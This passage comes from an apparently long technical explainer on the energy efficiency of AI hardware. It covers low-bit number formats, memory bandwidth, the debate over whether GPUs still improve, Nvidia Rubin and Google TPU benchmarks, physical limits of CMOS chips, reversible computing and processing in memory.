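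This gain is now fairly close to its limit. With 225 tokens per expert and 4-bit weights, the chips do 900 operations per byte of weights, while the B300 needs 1,875 to keep its 4-bit circuits busy. A group twice as large would nearly reach that number, and adding more chips beyond that would save little energy on weights.

### How short numbers can get

A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. In the floating-point version that Nvidia uses, they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or a minus sign. Each small group of weights is multiplied by a shared scale factor so that these values can cover the range of a network's weights. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, has one 8-bit factor for every 16 weights, so each weight takes up 4.5 bits on average. A rival standard, MXFP4, has one for every 32 weights and uses 4.25 bits per weight.

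These details determine whether 4 bits are enough. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the DeepSeek-R1 model from 8 bits to NVFP4 lowered its scores on two tests of knowledge and science by one point each and raised its score on a mathematics test by two. In training, a model using MXFP4 needed 36 percent more text, and therefore 36 percent more arithmetic, to reach the same loss as one using NVFP4. The difference arises because MXFP4 uses a quarter of a bit less per weight and a coarser kind of scale factor.

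A 2-bit number could take only four values. Ibarra and colleagues describe a format, supported by Rubin, that stores a 3-bit index for each weight. The index points to one of eight values in a small table that 512 weights share. Including the table, each weight takes up 3.125 bits. For Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this cuts the weights from about 1,490 gigabytes in MXFP4 to 1,094, so they fit on four Rubin packages instead of six.

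However, the chip still multiplies 8-bit numbers, at half the speed of 4-bit arithmetic. The format therefore helps when reading weights is the bottleneck, as it is with few users, but reduces speed when arithmetic is the bottleneck.

### Memory has fallen behind

Ma and Patterson calculate that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The speed figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but AI developers hardly use. The gap between speed and bandwidth growth is wider for AI formats. From the V100 to Rubin, peak dense speed rose 280-fold and bandwidth about 24-fold.

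Shorter numbers close much of that gap, because the same bandwidth carries four times as many 4-bit weights as 16-bit ones. Rubin's memory delivers about 98 times as many weights per second as the V100's. Rubin can do about 800 operations in the time it takes to fetch one weight, up from 278 on the V100. If number formats stop shrinking, memory will also lose this source of improvement.

Bandwidth has grown because each generation of HBM is faster and because Nvidia has put more stacks around each GPU. The figures below, from Ma and Patterson, are the maximum for each generation:

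| Memory | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GB) | Nvidia generation | Stacks per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | Volta | 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | Ampere | 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | Hopper | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | Blackwell | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin | 8 |

HBM4 is faster than the previous generation because it has twice as many connections, though each one is slightly slower. To reach Nvidia's figure of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, the stacks must run about a third faster than the value in the table. vLLM's post of October 2026 lists Rubin's bandwidth as 2.4 times that of the GB200, or about 19 terabytes a second, so some Rubin systems may fall short of the original specification.

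The amount of data a chip can read per joule matters most when a model writes an answer for a single user. It rose 3.2-fold in nine years, or about 14 percent a year. The chips' memory has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while ordinary DRAM became cheaper over a similar period. A surge in demand then raised all memory prices in 2026.

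The delay of a memory read has not improved, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a collection of benchmark reports from a chip research firm. Bandwidth helps when a chip can request a lot of data at once. But a model writing one answer has to go through its layers in order, and at each step the chip waits for the first data to arrive.

### Dettmers's case that GPUs no longer improve

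Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance per unit of cost in about 2018, and that everything since has been "one-off features", each of which gave a large gain when it arrived and nothing further. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and, most recently, 4-bit numbers.

He is qualified to make this claim about number formats because much of his research was on compressing language models. His work on scaling laws for low-precision inference compared formats and group sizes to find the best ones, and he says hardware makers have already adopted the results. From here he expects only trade-offs, in which a chip gains efficiency in memory but loses it in arithmetic, or the reverse. Rubin's 3-bit format, announced later, is such a trade-off.

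That leaves improvements to the whole rack, such as moving KV caches efficiently between machines. Dettmers considers these important but expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also forecasts a plateau in AI itself, which depends on much more than chips.

Nvidia's specifications support his case more strongly than his post does. Peak efficiency grew by about 49 percent a year from the V100 to Rubin, doubling every 1.7 years. Without tensor cores, which the V100 already had, and without shorter number formats, it grew by 17 percent a year. If the only remaining gains come from manufacturing, at 15 percent a year, efficiency will take five years to double.

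Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a GPU costs $1.84 an hour for a GB200 and $3.57 an hour for Rubin. By those figures, a dollar spent on Rubin buys 18 percent less 16-bit arithmetic than a dollar spent on a GB200, but 80 percent more 4-bit arithmetic and about 40 percent more memory bandwidth.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the reply. Fu argues that developers use so little of their hardware's capacity that better software could bring large gains even if chips stopped improving. Leading training runs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, reach only about 20 percent of peak speed, and inference often runs below 10 percent. Fu also expects gains from 4-bit training, and notes that the models of 2025 were trained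 on older chips and so did not yet show the effect of newer ones.

The 20 percent depends on which peak one divides by. DeepSeek trained a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported about 2.66 million GPU-hours for it. By the $6ND$ rule, each GPU averaged

$$\frac{6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12}}{2.66 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

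That is 17 percent of a Hopper chip's peak at 8 bits, the format DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, and 35 percent of its peak at 16 bits. Utilization is low partly because shorter formats double the peak without doubling the speed of the rest of the system.

Still, a run at 17 percent of peak speed has room to improve. Raising utilization from 20 to 40 percent would halve training time, but would cut energy use by somewhat less than half because busy chips draw more power. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could double peak speed on Blackwell and Rubin. Both gains are one-off features in Dettmers's sense; utilization, for example, cannot pass 100 percent. Together they could speed up training by perhaps a factor of four, about as much as a decade of manufacturing progress at the present pace.

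Single-digit utilization is weaker evidence of waste in inference, because memory bandwidth usually limits decode. It is better to compare speed with the bandwidth limit, though the gap can be wide there too. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software that compiles an entire model into one continuously running GPU program instead of thousands of short ones. On eight B200s with 8-bit weights, it generated 340 tokens a second for a single user, three times the best earlier result at that precision. The arithmetic circuits ran at less than 0.1 percent of their peak. Memory bandwidth would have allowed about 1,500 tokens a second, so TileRT reached less than a quarter of that limit.

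Fu's point about older chips has already partly come true. Almost no 2025 models were trained on 72-GPU systems, but OpenAI used them to train GPT-6 Astra.

### Tokens per megawatt from Hopper to Blackwell

A more direct measure is the number of tokens a system generates per second for each megawatt it draws. SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark, InferenceX, measures this for chips from several makers. A system that generates 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt uses 10 joules per token.

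The result depends heavily on how fast each user receives the text. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Two chips can therefore look similar at low speed and very different near the highest speed the older one can reach, and vendors tend to quote the comparison at high speed.

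This explains the wide range of claims about Blackwell. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites InferenceX results in which the GB300 produces up to 10 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper with the model Kimi K2.6, and up to 20 times as many with GLM-5.1. Converge Digest reports a factor of up to 50 from the same benchmark. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* describes a test by Nvidia in which the factor reaches 80 with Kimi K3.

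The chips alone cannot account for such numbers. At 4 bits, the B300 has 3.8 times the peak efficiency that Hopper has at 8 bits. It moves less data to and from memory per joule than the H200, the later Hopper chip with faster memory, but its weights are half as long, so it can read 1.7 times as many of them per joule. The remaining factor must come from the 72-chip groups, newer software and the choice of the most favourable speed. Hopper is at a further disadvantage with Kimi K3 because it has to spread the model over several servers with slow connections between them. The model's weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes even at 4 bits, and a server with eight H200s has only 1,128 gigabytes of memory.

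### What Rubin added

Early figures for Rubin come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, and were the basis for its claim of ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues point out that the comparison uses a GB200 with software from 2025, at the one speed where Rubin's lead is largest. They compared the same Rubin data with their own measurements of a GB300 from July 2026:

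| Tokens a second per user | Rubin's output per megawatt relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 times |
| 200 | about 4 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB300 cannot reach this speed |

At 300 tokens a second, Rubin used about 10 joules per token and the GB300 about 56, including the energy for cooling and reading prompts. The gap was this large mainly because the GB300 can barely run at that speed. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's data, which came from a pre-production rack running DeepSeek-R1, an old model by then. Rubin's lead might have been bigger with a larger model or later software.

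A twofold gain at ordinary speeds, about a year after the GB300, is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". The gain is close to what would be expected from the specifications, since Rubin reads 1.7 times as much data per joule as the B300 and does 1.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers lists better memory as a one-off feature, but it has turned out to be repeatable.

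The training results support him more. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training. Rubin's power limit is about 1.6 times as high, so if both chips ran near their limits, the energy needed for the same training run fell by less than a fifth. The speedup was similar in MLPerf's September inference test, where a 72-chip Rubin system was 95 percent faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

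Nvidia claims its largest gains for agents. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports an Nvidia test in which Rubin processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on recorded coding sessions. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than ten times over the previous generation on MLPerf Endpoints, another agent benchmark. A post written jointly by vLLM and Nvidia reports 7.8 times the output per GPU of a GB200.

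Such leaps are possible because agents can overflow a machine's memory. A server avoids most of the work of rereading an agent's history if it still has the KV cache from the previous step. When SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K3 on B300s with recorded sessions, output rose until about eight sessions were running at once. Beyond that, the caches no longer fitted in HBM, and the share of text the server could reuse fell from a possible 95 percent to under 10, so it had to process about 18 times as much text from scratch. A system with somewhat more room for caches, or better software for moving them to other memory, can avoid this and appear many times more efficient. Anyone running agents on an overloaded machine does benefit, but Nvidia will not get the same gain again by adding the same amount of memory next time.

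Research from Epoch AI also shows how much memory and links contribute. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li introduces an index that rates chips on arithmetic, memory and links. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to all the AI chips that companies have bought. It reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for agents therefore grew 1.8 times as much as arithmetic alone would suggest, though these totals include purchases of additional chips and so do not measure efficiency.

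### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own accelerators, so its progress helps show which limits apply to everyone and not just Nvidia. Futurum Group's *Google Debuts Ironwood TPU to Drive Inference-Focused AI Architecture at Scale* reports that Ironwood, the seventh TPU, does twice as much work per watt as the sixth and almost 30 times as much as the second, from 2017. Nvidia's efficiency gain from the V100 at 16 bits to the B200 at 8 bits was tenfold. Google started from a less efficient chip, and the two companies' chips are now about equally efficient. XPU.pub finds that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell and matches its peak speed at 8 bits.

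SemiAnalysis compares the chips at 8 bits, because Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic, and by cost instead of power. Its *AI inference glossary* lists $0.181 per million tokens for Ironwood, $0.222 for the B200 and $0.276 for the B300. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives TPUs an advantage of up to 50 percent in performance per dollar, which matches the difference between Ironwood and the B300. Because the chips are so similar in power and peak speed, Ironwood's lower cost is probably due more to the price of the chips than to energy.

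Google has one easy step left that Nvidia has already taken. Its next inference chip, the TPU v8i, adds 4-bit arithmetic.

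## The calculated efficiency limit of silicon chips

Silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 before they reach a physical limit. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give this estimate, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Newer chips have achieved only a small part of that improvement. But the estimate covers only arithmetic circuits and the short wires between them. In the chip industry's roadmap, logic gates become only about twice as efficient by 2037.

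### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. Picture a bit as a single gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset the bit to 0 without knowing its value, one removes the partition and pushes the molecule into the left half with a piston. A single molecule at temperature $T$ in a volume $v$ exerts a pressure of $kT/v$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume from $v_0$ therefore takes at least this much work:

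$$W = \int_{v_0/2}^{v_0} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

The molecule has the same thermal energy afterwards, so all the work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

This minimum depends only on temperature, so changing a transistor's material or size cannot lower it. Ho and colleagues give $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, which is $kT$ without the factor of $\ln 2$, but their later ranges are so wide that the error hardly matters.

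### Why a working switch needs more energy

A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross it. The chance of crossing a barrier of height $E$ is roughly $e^{-E/kT}$. For a barrier of $kT \ln 2$, that chance is one half, so the transistor would be useless as a switch.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If each transistor has one chance to fail in every clock cycle, the chip has about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ chances to fail each second. An energy barrier of 40 $kT$ would allow about 600 errors a second. At 60 $kT$ there would be one error every nine days, and at 70 $kT$ one about every 540 years. A reliable bit therefore needs about 70 $kT$, which is about a hundred times the Landauer limit. In *Reversible Computing* (2004), the computer scientist Michael Frank used a round figure of 100 $kT$.

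Speed adds to this, because a transistor must carry far more current when on than when off. At room temperature, changing the gate voltage by 60 millivolts changes a weak current by a factor of ten at most. Logic could in theory work on a 36-millivolt supply, but the "on" current would be only four times the "off" current. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage low and 0.3 delivers enough current. Other studies found that multipliers use the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, they run so slowly that leakage uses more energy than the lower voltage saves.

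### From one switch to one multiplication

Ho and colleagues calculated the energy of one 4-bit operation as

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first term is the heat from switching one transistor, $Q_S$, times the number of transistors that switch, $N_T$. The second term is the energy needed to charge and discharge $N$ wires of average length $L$ and capacitance per unit length $C_L$ at voltage $V$.

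| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per millimetre) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The heat per switch is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which has 368 transistors: 6 in each of its 16 AND gates, 28 in each of its 8 full adders and 12 in each of its 4 half adders. They rounded this down to 300, since designers can often merge parts of a circuit, and assumed that a tenth of the transistors switch during one operation.

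The upper figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overhead. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 still uses ten times as many per operation as the about 4,800 in a 16-bit multiplier alone.

Ho and colleagues also calculated leakage but left it out. By one published figure for transistors of about 10 nanometres, 80 billion transistors would together leak only about 10 milliwatts. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest voltages in the table, because at 0.1 volts a circuit with so little leakage would switch very slowly, and each operation would leak for longer. Lowering the threshold voltage would make the circuit faster but increase leakage exponentially.

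With every parameter at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors use 52 attojoules (aJ, millionths of a picojoule) per operation and wires use 55, which gives about $9.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule, or about 210 aJ per operation. This estimate is lower because a high value for either transistor or wire energy makes the total high, even when the other is low.

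The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in each direction. One standard deviation either side of the central figure of about 200 is roughly 40 to 1,000, close to the 50 to 1,000 that Ho and colleagues quote. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the sampled outcomes lie outside that range.

### How much of the room newer chips have used

The factor of 200 depends on a conversion between number formats. Multiplying two $n$-bit numbers digit by digit takes about $n^2$ one-bit products, so Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This converts $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule to $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, based on its dense speed.

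The same rule gives a limit for each format, which can then be compared with Nvidia's specifications for Rubin:

| Format | Limit (trillion FLOP per joule) | H100 | Room left for H100 | Rubin | Room left for Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.4 | 207 times | 1.7 | 170 times |
| 8-bit | 1,180 | 2.8 | 420 times | 7.6 | 155 times |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | 2.8 | 1,700 times | 15.2 | 310 times |

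The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so its last row uses its 8-bit speed. From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.2 at 16 bits and 5.4 at 4 bits. The B200 is slightly more efficient than Rubin at 16 bits, but the calculated limit is still 140 times higher.

The 4-bit row is the most direct comparison, because the calculation was for 4-bit numbers. In that row, Rubin has more room for improvement than the original factor of 200, because real chips gain less efficiency from shorter numbers than the conversion assumes. Going from 16 to 4 bits makes Rubin 8.75 times as efficient and the B200 only four times as efficient.

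Dally's slow 4-bit test chip, which has no HBM, is within a factor of 50 of the limit, so much of Rubin's gap to the limit comes from the way fast commercial chips work rather than from their transistors.

Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware rises by 40 percent a year. At that rate, chips would take about 17 years to go from Rubin's efficiency to the calculated limit, which is 310 times higher. At 15 percent a year, the pace TSMC claims for its manufacturing, they would take about 41 years.

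### Memory and links between chips

The calculation leaves out off-chip memory, links between chips and cooling. Cooling hardly affects the ratio between the limit and present efficiency, because the energy it needs is roughly proportional to the heat the chips produce, so it lowers both by about the same factor.

Memory matters much more. Ho and colleagues list a cost of about 5 picojoules for each bit read from DRAM and 1 to 10 for each bit sent off the chip, but neither enters their model. Even at 3 picojoules per bit, the low end for current HBM, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 12 picojoules, or 12,000 femtojoules (fJ). An operation takes 66 fJ at Rubin's peak efficiency and 0.21 fJ at the calculated limit. The table shows what happens if arithmetic reaches the limit and memory stays as it is:

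| Operations per fetched weight | Energy per operation with Rubin's arithmetic (fJ) | With arithmetic at the limit (fJ) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (writing for one user) | 6,070 | 6,000 | 1.01 times |
| 450 (225 tokens at once) | 92 | 27 | 3.4 times |
| 10,000 | 67 | 1.4 | 47 times |

At the efficiency limit, a chip would have to use each weight in about 56,000 operations before the arithmetic took as much energy as fetching the weight. A language model serving one user would therefore gain almost nothing from reaching the limit.

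The energy used by links between chips would become a problem even in training. In the example trillion-parameter training run, the links used about 0.6 megajoules of the 84 that each update took. Making everything else 200 times as efficient would cut the rest to about 0.4 megajoules, less than the links use.

### Why the industry roadmap shows less room

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineering society IEEE, projects the properties of transistors up to 2037. In *Industry perspective*, Frank and Edwards (2025) write that public roadmaps show gate-level efficiency rising only about twofold over the next dozen years. In their earlier slides, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), they estimated that efficiency could rise about eightfold in total before thermal noise becomes a problem.

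Frank works for Vaire Computing, a London company that develops reversible chips, and the 2025 article argues for that technology. He so has an interest in showing that ordinary chips are near their limit, although the twofold figure comes from the industry's roadmap.

The thermal limit applies to a single barrier, but a signal in a real circuit must charge the gates of several transistors and the wires leading to them. On the roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal stops falling around 2030 at about 0.2 fJ, roughly 70,000 times the Landauer limit. This is about as much energy as Ho and colleagues' central estimate allows for an entire 4-bit operation.

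Most of the disagreement comes from the inputs. The first column below gives Ho and colleagues' estimates for recent chips, the second gives the IRDS values they cite for 2037, and the third gives the midpoints of their ranges. The IRDS projects gate pitch, which is the spacing of transistors. The table uses Ho and colleagues' assumption that wires are five times as long as the gate pitch.

| | Recent chips | Roadmap for 2037 | Midpoint of the ranges |
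|---|---|---|---|
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per millimetre) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | 240 | 190 | 49 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.245 |
| Energy per wire, $CV^2$ (aJ) | 24 | 14 | 0.19 |
| Gain over recent chips | – | 1.7 times | 127 times |

With the roadmap's values, the wire formula gives a gain of 1.7, close to Frank and Edwards's twofold gain. Frank and Edwards calculate that running ordinary circuits at 0.245 volts would increase efficiency by another factor of about six, for a total gain of about 12. The rest of Ho and colleagues' gain depends on much shorter wires with a third of the present capacitance.

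The record on capacitance supports the roadmap, since Ho and colleagues found that the industry's value for capacitance per millimetre stayed the same from 2007 to 2022. But TSMC's plans suggest faster improvement than a doubling in a dozen years. Cutting power by up to 30 percent from N2 to A14 would improve efficiency by a factor of up to 1.4 in about three years, which is half of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

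In June 2026, IBM announced an experimental sub-1-nanometre process that could reach the market in about five years. The evidence from this process is less clear because reports of its efficiency differ. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than IBM's 2021 chip, a factor of up to 1.7. *This is the next jump in technology* (Greene, 2026) reports that it uses 70 percent less energy than the current generation, which would make it 3.3 times as efficient.

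Frank's earlier forecast was about right on the energy level but too early on the date. In 2004, Frank suggested that leakage might stop the switching energy of the smallest transistors from falling below about 5 aJ, a level then four to eight years away. According to the 2023 slides, the industry was at about 5 aJ in 2022 and could still go somewhat lower.

A computer's efficiency depends on its design as well as its gates, so a limit on gates is not a limit on whole computers. Frank and Edwards compare the supercomputer ASCI Red, from 1997, with Frontier, from 2022, which is about 42,000 times as efficient. They attribute a factor of about 200 to better transistors and another factor of about 200 to better design. If transistors now improve only twofold, most of any further gain will have to come from design.

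### Recovering energy with slow switching

Both estimates assume that a chip turns the energy of every signal into heat. Reversible computers are designed to return most of that energy to the power supply.

An ordinary gate connects a capacitor straight to the full supply voltage, which wastes $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ however good the transistor is. Suppose instead that the supply voltage rises steadily over a time $T$. The current is then $I = CV/T$, and a path with resistance $R$ turns this much energy into heat:

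$$I^2 R T = \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2$$

Doubling the charging time halves the energy lost as heat. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply, returning energy to it. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

The charge can only flow back if the circuit still has a path for it, and opening the right path requires a record of whether the bit is 0 or 1. An ordinary AND gate loses this kind of information, because an output of 0 can come from three pairs of inputs. Thornton (2026) points out in *RENESIS* that when a slow-switching circuit erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy and not just the tiny Landauer minimum. Reversible circuits therefore keep enough information to run each step backwards, which takes extra gates and wires.

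Slowing down helps only up to a point. Thornton gives the energy per cycle as

$$E(T) \approx \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2 + E_{\text{fixed}} + P_{\text{leak}}\,T$$

The middle term covers losses that do not depend on speed. The last term is leakage, which increases with time. The speed is best when the first and last terms are equal.

These circuits also charge a wire in every cycle, even when the data do not change. An ordinary circuit in which a tenth of the wires switch uses $0.1\,CV^2$ per wire per cycle. Ramping the voltage up and down slowly, over a time $T$ each way, loses $2(RC/T)CV^2$, so it saves energy only when $T$ is more than $20RC$.

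### What it costs in chips

Most designs carry every signal on two wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. The inverter in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) has six transistors instead of the usual two. Signals must also arrive in step with a four-phase power supply. For this reason, half of the 22 gates in the paper's circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers are inverters or buffers, most of which only delay a signal.

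The larger drawback is reduced speed. FirstPrinciples explains that running a chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two such chips do the same work as one full-speed chip with half the power. By the same rule, doing that work with a tenth of the energy takes ten times as many chips.

At 2023 prices, this would not have been worth the money. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. Spending another $30,000 on a second chip to halve the electricity bill would therefore save $1,500. The trade makes more sense if chips become much cheaper, or if a company cannot get more power at any price. Cooler chips can also sit closer together.

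Frank and Edwards's largest calculated gain is about 400-fold over ordinary circuits at the same low voltage. It has the same drawback of applying at low power, about 10 milliwatts per chip, while an H100 draws 700 watts. The calculation also leaves out the extra circuitry that reversible designs need.

### Simulations and test chips

Detailed circuit simulations show much smaller gains. Łukowski and colleagues found energy savings of up to about five times at reduced speed with a 16-nanometre TSMC process. Some charge never returned because a transistor in the return path switched off once the voltage fell below the transistor's threshold. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) reports savings of up to 3.8 times for single gates and 5.3 times for an adder. In the circuit analysis in *Kinetic Inductors Enable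 Reversible Logic* (2026), 29/30 of the energy passes from one clock cycle to the next.

Vaire has tested a chip called Ice River, which is made with an older 22-nanometre process. According to Frank, it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. In May, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025) had reported a saving of 50 percent in initial tests.

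The difference may come from what Vaire measured. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports a factor of 1.77 (a 44 percent saving) for a simple bank of capacitors and 1.41 (a 29 percent saving) for an adder, which is closer to useful work.

A 30 percent saving is about what TSMC promises from N2 to A14 with the same style of logic. Vaire's stated goal is a factor of 4,000, according to eeNews Europe. Vaire's engineers deliberately kept the chip's logic simple to concentrate on the power supply, so later chips could do considerably better.

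Reversible logic may also leave much of a chip's energy use unchanged. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) attributes 30 to 60 percent of the energy use in conventional chips to wires and their amplifiers. If that share of the original energy use remained, even logic gates that used no energy would cut the total by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3. A reversible processor could drive some of those wires with slow voltage ramps too, but it would still have to fetch its weights from memory.

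Very cold circuits can come closer to the Landauer limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches with about five times the minimum energy at −269 °C, where the minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy pumping out the heat to bring the minimum total back up to the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators use more.

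## Computing in memory and other alternatives to the conventional design

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers have long tried to copy how it stores and processes information in the same place. Chips built on this idea can use much less energy than a GPU when one person uses a small language model. But in published measurements, busy GPUs still do better with larger models, mainly because memory close to the arithmetic circuits can't hold much data.

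### What the brain's 20 watts shows

The brain proves that no law of physics requires megawatts for human-level thinking, but not that silicon can match it or that AI uses more energy than a person on every task. Google's median chat prompt uses 0.24 Wh, as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. Hausfather estimated that a coding-agent prompt uses 150 Wh, as much as the brain uses in seven and a half hours. Many people would need longer than that to do the same work.

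Computers seem to need far more energy than brains to learn. Twenty years of brain activity takes about 3.5 megawatt-hours, while the example training run for a trillion-parameter model takes 117 GWh on older chips, about 33,000 times as much. But a company can copy a trained model to thousands of machines, whereas every person has to learn separately. The brain also starts with a structure that evolution produced over hundreds of millions of years.

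Even the brain spends far more energy on moving information than on processing it. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, of which about 1.67 watts go to communication and only 0.05 watts to computation. Most of the rest goes into changing synapses, the connections between neurons. The total stays low because most neurons are silent at any moment and each synapse stores its own strength. Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu (2025), in *Memory Wall is not gone*, note that a synapse can store and process information by moving charge a few hundred nanometres.

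### Computing inside a memory chip or next to it

Processing in memory puts small processors on the DRAM chip itself, so that when the chip opens a row of cells, they can use the bits without sending them to another chip. In processing near memory, the arithmetic circuits are on a separate chip very close by. Many papers call both "processing in memory", but Ma and Patterson distinguish them because they have different strengths. Processing in memory delivers 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt, and processing near memory delivers 2 to 5 times.

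How much this saves depends on how often the computer reuses each number. The table applies both ranges to the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, assuming that arithmetic takes the same energy as before:

| Fall in energy per output token | Processing near memory | Processing in memory |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 1,000-token context | 2.0 to 4.8 times | 4.8 to 9.0 times |
| 100 users, 1,000-token contexts | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
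| 100 users, 100,000-token contexts | 1.8 to 3.3 times | 3.3 to 4.7 times |

Ma and Patterson still prefer processing near memory to processing in memory for data centres. Manufacturers optimise DRAM processes for storage, so arithmetic circuits made with those processes are slower and use more power, and a memory chip can tolerate only a little extra heat. The circuits also take up room that could hold data, and the chips cost more per gigabyte because fewer suppliers make them, and in smaller numbers.

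Processing in memory is also hard to program. Each small processor can access only its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers would have to split the 70-gigabyte model into at least 1,100 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. With processing near memory, each piece can be 16 to 32 gigabytes, so three to five are enough. Ma and Patterson consider processing in memory more practical on phones, where models are smaller and serve one person.

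### Stacking memory and logic

An ordinary accelerator connects to its memory along the edges of the chip, which limits the number of wires. Stacking the two puts connections across the whole surface and makes them much shorter.

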